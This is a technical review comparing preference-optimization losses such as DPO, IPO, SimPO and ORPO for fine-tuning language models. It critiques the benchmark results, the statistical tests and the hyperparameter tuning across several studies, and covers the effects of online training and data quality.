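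Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested whether ORPO and ASFT perform worse when fine-tuning is a separate stage. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the only training data.

| Procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT, then the full loss with its fine-tuning term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

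Separating the SFT and preference stages raised ORPO's score to match DPO's 23.4%. Both methods did worse when the loss kept its fine-tuning term, even after a separate SFT stage. A larger weight λ on the preference term might have narrowed the gap for the one-stage versions, which did best at λ = 1, the highest value in the search.

Adding a β inside the sigmoid helped further. For the 8B model fine-tuned on UltraChat, tuning β raised the win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Without a tuned β, ASFT's summaries were preferred in at most 44% of comparisons, not far above the SFT model's 36%.

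With about 10% of UltraChat (20,000 examples) for SFT, every loss reached at least 95% of the performance it had with the full dataset. With only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, perhaps because their scores use the reference policy.

### Results on summaries and chat

In the summarisation test, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each version of the 3B model with those in the dataset. The versions trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and the ASFT version won 87.2%. With 500 examples, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the results don't show which of the seven is best. Tang and colleagues' earlier study of loss functions also found similar peak performance across losses on this task.

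The chat results are more informative. The table gives the win rate, in percent, for each loss at its best settings. The fourth column averages the win rates from the three best settings, to check that a high score did not come from one lucky run.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of best three, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | – | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
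| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

At 3B, all eight losses score within 1.1 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks, by at least 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. The four pairwise losses are within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so none of them is a clear winner. Of the four, ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest average across the three settings.

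The average gap between the two groups on AlpacaEval 2 is 5.1 points. That converts to a little under 50 Elo points, about a sixth of the range that Mahadik and colleagues found by tuning DPO on one model. The conversion is rough because the models and judges differ, but a developer could easily lose more performance by choosing a poor learning rate than by choosing a pointwise loss.

On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one. The gap was small on AlpacaEval 2, where the pairwise SimPO scored 23.1% and the pointwise Cal-DPO 22.5%. It was larger on Arena-Hard, but the pairwise losses also differed widely from each other, with SimPO at 22.3% and IPO at 15.9%, compared with 12.7% for Cal-DPO. For this model and benchmark, the choice among pairwise losses could matter more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise.

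Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models on worked mathematics solutions and tested them on six sets of problems with checkable answers, so no judge was needed. At 7B, the pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped, with average accuracies between 28.4% and 30.2%. At 14B, the pairwise losses scored 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise losses 30.8% to 31.0%. The difference came from the harder problems. On GSM8K, the easiest set, the pointwise loss Cal-DPO had the highest accuracy at 14B.

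Methods differ both in their scores and in how they use them, so comparing whole methods leaves some doubt about which difference causes a gap in results. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore used the same score in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points at 14B and by 0.2 at 7B. With a score based on the forward KL divergence, it led by 0.9 and 0.3. ORPO and ASFT also share a score, and they differed by 7.4 points on the 8B chat model. These same-score comparisons are better evidence than the group averages that the pairwise form itself helps.

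### What the permutation test can establish

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gap between the groups could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two labelled groups of four. If being pairwise made no difference to quality, the real grouping would be no more likely than any other to give the first group its largest lead. At 8B, the real grouping gave the largest lead on each of four measures: AlpacaEval 2 with and without length correction, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The p-value for each is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014.

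With four pairwise and four pointwise losses, the lowest possible p-value is 0.014. The test gives this value whenever every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one, regardless of the size of the gap. The four measures also come from the same trained models, so their results are not independent. At 3B, the p-value was 0.014 for the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and for Arena-Hard, 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate, and 0.443 for MT-Bench, where the groups differed by 0.01 points out of ten.

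The test also treats each loss's score as fixed. Each point in the search was a single training run, so the test does not account for how much a score would vary with the random seed. The averages over three settings are somewhat reassuring, since at 8B they separate the groups just as clearly.

### Prompt-specific bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses do worse because of what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives all responses to a prompt. Only pointwise losses directly push the model to adjust this average, which may leave less of its capacity for ranking difficult pairs.

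They expect this to matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks the model has capacity for both jobs, and on very hard ones it has too little to remove the bias at all. They place the summaries in the easy category, UltraFeedback with the 3B model in the hard one, and UltraFeedback with the two larger models in between.

A toy experiment reproduces this pattern. Each of its 2,000 examples had one number as the prompt and two as responses, and the higher response was almost always preferred. In the biased version, Gorbatovski and colleagues added 0.9 to both responses for half of the prompt range. They then trained small neural networks with one to eight hidden units, repeating each test 1,000 times. Without the bias, all the losses ranked responses equally well. With the bias, the results overlapped for one hidden unit, pairwise losses were more accurate for three, and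 the difference disappeared above four.

The intraclass correlation measures the bias. It is high when the two responses to a prompt get similar scores and approaches −1 when their scores are opposites. In the toy experiment, pointwise losses lowered the correlation more than pairwise losses did. With real models, pointwise losses also gave a lower correlation on the 8B chat task, but the 3B results were mixed.

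The real-model measurements support only part of the explanation. They suggest that pointwise losses change the average scores more, as their formulas imply, but not that this uses up capacity needed for ranking. The idea of intermediate difficulty is also hard to test without a way to measure difficulty beforehand.

Another problem is that the toy experiment fixed β at 1, while the best values for the real models were far smaller, such as 0.0003 for NCA on the 8B model. At that value, if both log-ratios were −100, NCA's net push to raise the two scores together would be only about 6% as strong as its push on either score. The bias could still matter if log-ratios reached the thousands, but at smaller values the loss is almost linear and behaves much like a pairwise one.

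A nearly linear loss has a different weakness, because its gradient shrinks little on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Suppose the winner's log-ratio is 150 and the loser's is −150. At DPO's best β of 0.003, the pair's weight has dropped to 58% of its initial value, while NCA's pushes on the winner and the loser are both still above 90% of theirs. Gorbatovski and colleagues also mention this continued training on easy pairs. It could explain at least part of the gap without invoking prompt-specific bias.

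### Why IPO did so much better than in the SimPO paper

IPO's results show how much a ranking can depend on tuning. In the SimPO paper, the Mistral-7B base model reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% with IPO and 21.5% with SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model and the same two datasets. They got 24.5% with IPO, the best result of the eight losses, and 23.1% with SimPO. A different SFT model or a change in the judge should have affected both losses, but SimPO's score rose by less than two points while IPO's more than doubled.

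The best value of τ was 0.001, which gives IPO a target gap of 500. At a more conventional τ of 0.1, the target is only 5, or less than 0.02 per token over a 300-token response, so the policy would barely change. A β that is too large harms DPO less, because its loss sets no fixed target. A search that leaves out very small values therefore handicaps IPO more than DPO.

Software may also have affected the results. Zhao and colleagues found IPO worse than DPO even after tuning both, but they used the TRL library's version of IPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues summed them, as in the original IPO loss.

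Gorbatovski and colleagues' own tuning was not perfectly equal across methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried seven values of β for SimPO but only one learning rate and one ratio of margin to β. On Mistral, they also varied SimPO's margin, and they tried 11 values of β for ORPO but six for DPO and IPO. IPO's first place on Mistral is more convincing because IPO had one of the smaller searches.

### Which components help when combined

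In the RainbowPO paper, Zhao and colleagues tested individual parts of losses rather than complete methods. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on pairs made from its own responses, as in the SimPO paper. They added each part to plain DPO, and most also to length-normalized DPO. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4 as judge.

| Part | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
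|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Blended reference and margin | 40.2 | 47.5 |
| Contextual scaling | 41.1 | 45.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| Constant margin | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Squared loss instead of logistic | 39.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning term | – | 39.9 |

Contextual scaling, from MallowsPO, multiplies each pair's score gap by a factor that is larger when the reference policy is more certain about the tokens in the two responses. Rejection sampling selects training responses so that they look more like samples from the optimal policy. The standard error of each win rate is about 0.8 points, so differences of less than two points could be noise.

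Length normalization improved plain DPO the most, and the blended reference helped only when combined with it. The effects of these changes are therefore not independent, even though each changes a different part of the formula. The fine-tuning term did the most harm, which fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that ORPO and ASFT work better without it.

RainbowPO combines length normalization, the blended reference and contextual scaling. It reached 51.7% with an adjusted learning-rate warm-up. Removing length normalization lowered the result by 6.0 points, removing contextual scaling by 3.1, and removing the blended reference by 1.1. With Llama-3-70B as judge, removing the blended reference raised the result from 63.9% to 64.6%.

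Tuning also accounts for some of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues tuned plain DPO further, it reached 43.7%, almost the same as length-normalized DPO in the table. They also tuned the settings one component at a time on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the final combination received the longest search. RainbowPO and SimPO both scored about 48% after one epoch, and RainbowPO scored higher only with three.

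In the same one-epoch comparison, ORPO scored 22.9%, no better than the model before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their highest 8B score from a version of ORPO with β added and the fine-tuning term removed. The two experiments used different starting models and data, but the contrast shows that a result for "ORPO" means little without a description of the training procedure.

### Other comparisons

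*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks with less tuning. It used 13 benchmarks, including dialogue, mathematics, question answering and truthfulness, and started from models with SFT, without SFT, or with earlier instruction tuning. Preference training improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning, and small subsets of the data often gave nearly the full benefit. Starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the study used a fixed β and one model size. Because IPO is sensitive to τ, a ranking of losses at fixed settings is unreliable, so the findings about data and starting models are more useful.

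*ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that its loss beat the best carefully tuned SimPO results, and that its win rate on Mistral-Instruct was 12% higher than AlphaDPO's in relative terms. AlphaDPO was slightly ahead on one version of Llama-3-Instruct. This is a stronger test than a comparison with untuned rivals, but the results still come from the paper that introduces the loss.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compared the methods at typical settings as well as the best ones. At their best, DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO scored almost the same, and SimPO won only 51% of direct comparisons with either of the others. Across the whole search, SimPO and length-normalized DPO scored higher on average than DPO. A developer who can do only a few training runs may therefore get better results with either of these two methods, though a longer search would bring DPO to about the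 same level.

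## Comparisons on mathematics, across model sizes and with online training

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li compared losses on mathematics by training Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, in about 240 runs. The preference pairs consisted of the models' own responses, while SFT used the dataset's solutions. All methods shared the same code, optimizer and learning rate. Training was short, apparently about 150 updates per run.

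### Twenty DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters

Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 losses, using five random seeds per loss. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent for 11 of the losses.

| Loss | Mean | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
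| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, some variant is likely to look good by chance. Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, and estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point.

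The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With DPO's standard deviation and the corrected threshold, the chance is closer to 1%, and a variant would have to be almost eight points better than DPO for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ORPO's lead has an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points. That doesn't prove ORPO is better, since the best result among 19 variants may partly reflect luck, and all of them are compared with the same five DPO runs. But the data are compatible with gains that a developer would care about.

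Li finds no pattern in which kinds of change help, but the top five losses all do something to limit the fall in the better response's probability. ORPO has a fine-tuning term, DPO-Positive penalises the fall directly, SPPO and Cal-DPO set a separate target for the better response, and IPO stops widening the gap between the two responses once it reaches its target. CPO, in sixth place, also has a fine-tuning term. This pattern comes from looking at the results, so it needs a separate test, but it is plausible for mathematics, where a correct solution leaves less room for a better alternative than a chat answer does.

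The standard deviations are in doubt. Li discovered after the first experiments that the software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs were identical. Fixing the bug and retraining five methods at 1.5B changed DPO's accuracy from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. It also widened the range covered by DPO, IPO and KTO from 1.2 points to 3.2, so the estimate of one point seems to rest on the faulty runs. In the 20-variant sweep, 12 losses each reached exactly the same final training loss with all five seeds. Identical runs should produce identical answers, because the evaluation involved no random sampling, but the table lists a spread in accuracy for every loss, which the paper doesn't explain.

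Some of the study's loss labels are also ambiguous. It describes ODPO as online DPO, but Lambert uses the name for offset DPO, which requires a larger margin for stronger preferences. It describes RDPO as a "robust divergence penalty", but R-DPO in the SimPO paper is the loss with a length penalty. The sweep also includes "GPO", which is a family of losses, and the paper doesn't specify which member it tested.

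### SimPO's margin

SimPO's poor result probably comes from its hyperparameter settings rather than the loss itself. According to the study's main text, each variant used its published default settings, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With these values, the average log-probabilities of the two responses must differ by γ/β = 5 to meet the margin. SimPO's inventors recommend settings that require a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.75.

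A gap of 5 means that the winner's typical token must be about 150 times as likely as the loser's. Since no average log-probability can exceed zero, the loser's tokens would need a geometric mean probability below 0.7%. Text the model ordinarily generates has a far higher mean probability, so training can approach the margin only by making the rejected solution as improbable to the model as nonsense.

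The small β also means SimPO barely lowers a pair's weight as the pair becomes better separated. The weight is σ(γ − βM), where M is the difference between the two averages. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, raising M from 0 to 1 lowers the weight only from 0.62 to 0.60. At β = 2 and γ = 1, it would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. Li's version therefore gave almost equal weight to every pair, including those it had already separated well. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was also high. In the SimPO paper's own tests, training with SimPO at that rate lowered Llama-3's GSM8K score by about 20 points.

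The 11.5-point deficit is thus a result for one unsuitable configuration. It says little about how a tuned SimPO would do on mathematics.

### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

SimPO went from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT went from first among the offline methods to last. Li attributes this reversal to model size. The usual GSM8K score, called strict matching, counts an answer only if the model writes it in a prescribed form. Flexible extraction takes a number from anywhere in the output. The table shows how much the 7B ranking depends on which scoring method is used.

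| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible extraction, DPO leads and SimPO is the worst of the preference losses. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of good formatting. It could also mean that the model gives a correct formatted answer and then keeps writing, so that flexible extraction picks up a later number. Under either explanation, the model did solve the problems that strict extraction marks correct. If each method gets credit for the better of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, or about 11 of the 1,319 test problems. Even SimPO's two-point lead under strict extraction is only about 1.4 standard errors.

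The 7B results also come from effectively one run per method, because the seed bug made the repeats identical. All the 7B runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The main runs on smaller models updated every weight. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, so at 10⁻⁶ the 7B model may have changed too little for SimPO's excessive margin to do harm.

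Li tried to rule out LoRA as the cause by using it at 3B, where it made almost no difference. But there was no full-training run at 7B for comparison. Also, two of the three LoRA scores at 3B, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, equal the original full-training scores to the last digit, which would be a strange coincidence if the runs differed.

The 3B model is a poor test because its strict scores mostly measure formatting. Before training, it solved 62.9% of problems by flexible extraction but only 10.7% by strict matching. In the original full-training runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0%, but SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered flexible accuracy, to between 40.6% and 44.3%.

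### Why the differences vanish on MATH

At 1.5B parameters, the methods' GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points, from SimPO to an online method. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a range of 0.54 points. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

None of these models trained on MATH, however, so the experiment measures how far GSM8K training carries over to harder problems. Hardly any of it carried over with any method. The scores span 0.54 points, or 27 problems out of 5,000, which is less than one standard error of a single score, so the new ranking on MATH is not meaningful. The losses might still differ in models trained on competition problems. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on worked mathematics solutions, it was on the harder test sets that 14B models did better with pairwise losses than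 with pointwise ones.

The same applies to three tests of general knowledge and common sense, on which the trained 1.5B models differed by 0.47 points on average and the 7B models by 0.71. The short round of mathematics training did not visibly lower scores on these tests.

### A benchmark of 17 algorithms

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covers more kinds of algorithm. It includes more than 3,500 training runs of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summaries and the HH dialogues. Each of the 17 algorithms was tuned by searching over three values for each of three settings. The table gives some of the win rates against the SFT model, in percent, as judged by a seven-billion-parameter model.

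| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently strong methods, but it barely beat the SFT model on dialogues.

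These results don't show which offline loss is best. In this study, new preferences were collected during DPO training, and the paper specifies this for DPO alone among the preference losses, so DPO's lead over KTO and SLiC may come from fresher data. The study's β also differs from DPO's usual β, since its best value for summaries was zero, which would give no gradient in the DPO formula.

The evaluation used 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of six or seven points. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that always wrote the better answer would still win only about 70% of comparisons on average. The leading methods all have win rates near that limit, so real differences between them would be hard to see.

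### Offline against online training

A cleaner test keeps the loss fixed and changes when the responses are generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, and varied how often they updated the copy. In the offline runs they never updated it, so all responses came from the starting model. In the online runs they updated it after every training step. They also ran GRPO.

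They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model chose the best and worst responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
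| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copy updated every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval 2. The four online and semi-online methods scored within two points of one another on Math500, although GRPO uses a quite different loss. On mathematics, it was enough to update the copy of the model that generates responses once every 100 steps, so generation can run separately from training. In chat, training was unstable with such rare updates.

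Lanchantin and colleagues also added a fine-tuning term to the loss in online and semi-online DPO. It brought no benefit on mathematics, which they attribute to the log-probabilities of the correct answers hardly falling. Using every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference either.

During online training, the chat models' answers grew longer as they learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward length, so some of the chat gain may come from length despite the benchmark's correction for it. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas training on chat and mathematics together reached 57.3%.

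*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers a theoretical reason for the advantage of online training. With large enough batches, each update produces a policy that generates good responses more often. The next batch contains more comparisons among good responses, which makes the next update more accurate. An offline learner that samples only from the starting policy doesn't get these better comparisons.

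Online training works only if the starting model is good enough. In Li's experiments with a 1.5B model, an online method based on GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, against 49.1% for DPO. With a 0.5B model, it scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. Li suggests that the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. At 1.5B, the online run took about eight times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

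Even in offline training, it helps if the model being trained wrote the responses. *CroCo* (2026), which trains multilingual models on their own outputs, repeated its experiment on the nine-billion-parameter EuroLLM with responses from another model, Aya. The best gain over the baseline was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative, whereas the model's own responses had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that the origin of the data matters and not its quality. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Aya is a smaller model and its responses may also have been worse.

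### Data quality and the choice of loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the preference pairs while keeping the DPO loss fixed. They started from an eight-billion-parameter SFT model with a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.7%, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the loser was always the worst response, replacing a low-quality winner with the best response raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, replacing a high-quality loser with the worst response raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

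A better winner also widens the quality gap between winner and loser, so they tested the two effects separately. Improving the winners while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same winners added 0.8 to 1.4. By comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a difference of only 1.4 points between the best and worst of four tuned pairwise losses on their 8B chat model. GSM8K accuracy was much less sensitive to the data, ranging from 78.0% to 81.3% across the same UltraFeedback experiments.

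Their theory describes the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. If winners and losers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, it is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β).

Losing responses matter as much as winning ones, because the ratio depends on both distributions. But changing π_l has little effect if it affects only responses that are very unlikely under π_w, since the ratio is close to zero for those responses. This may be why training on very bad losing responses gives almost the same result as training on bad ones.

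Much of the benefit in these experiments came from imitating good responses. SFT on the best responses reached a win rate of 35.8%, while DPO reached 37.6% using those same responses as winners and samples from the current model as losers. Mixing in the model's own responses also helped. When they made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good winners, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

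*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Further SFT on reasoning traces from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 made the model worse. The developers then used the same kind of traces as winners and traces from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as losers. DPO on these pairs raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.6% to 62.7% on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, and from 67.8% to 75.1% on a coding test. Accuracy on the easier MATH problems fell from 94.4% to 92.4%.

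The two findings are compatible. Pan and colleagues' SFT model still had much to learn from imitating good answers, so better answers helped it most. The Olmo model had already learned what it could from imitation, but it could still learn from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

### The losses in released models

Most developers whose reports specify a loss chose length-normalized DPO, which averages over tokens as SimPO does but keeps the reference policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the same institute as Olmo, gives the most direct reason. Its developers tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only length-normalized DPO beat their starting checkpoint overall. After further tuning, they settled on β = 5.

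The Olmo 3 developers used the same loss and β a year later. *Limite 1B* (2026) also used them, to remove length bias.

For two responses of 500 tokens, a β of 5 on averaged log-ratios equals a β of 0.01 on summed log-ratios. Averaging matters even more for reasoning models, whose responses can be very long. Suppose two traces have 10,000 tokens each and the winner's log-ratio is higher by 0.01 per token. The summed gap is 100, so ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 gives the pair almost no weight, although the model has barely changed. With averaging and β = 5, the weight is still 0.49.

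*Thomson* (2026) adds a fine-tuning term to length-normalized DPO to stabilise training and keep the preferred responses from losing probability. The term's weight in the first DPO stage depends on the dataset, because open-ended tasks often have no single best response to imitate.

The fine-tuning term made a large difference on mathematics in *GroupDPO* (2026), which trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B with a loss that uses eight responses per prompt. Without the term, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 38.2% after 200 steps and zero at the end of training. With the term and the same β of 2, it was 50.6% after 500 steps and 46.5% at the end. Raising β to 10 reduced the late decline to less than one point. But the same kind of term lowered win rates in the chat comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues and in the RainbowPO paper.

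Details outside the loss can determine whether DPO works. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how DPO on Olmo's preference pairs at first reduced the model's accuracy below that of the SFT checkpoint. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks and uses a balancing mechanism to spread the tokens among them. This mechanism was set for the much higher learning rates of earlier training stages. After it was switched off, DPO improved the answers and preserved reasoning ability. The same recipe had caused no such drop in a model without experts.

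Lambert also discusses two models from 2025. Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalized DPO on partly fresh data before a final round of reinforcement learning, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with binary classifier optimization, a pointwise loss. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.
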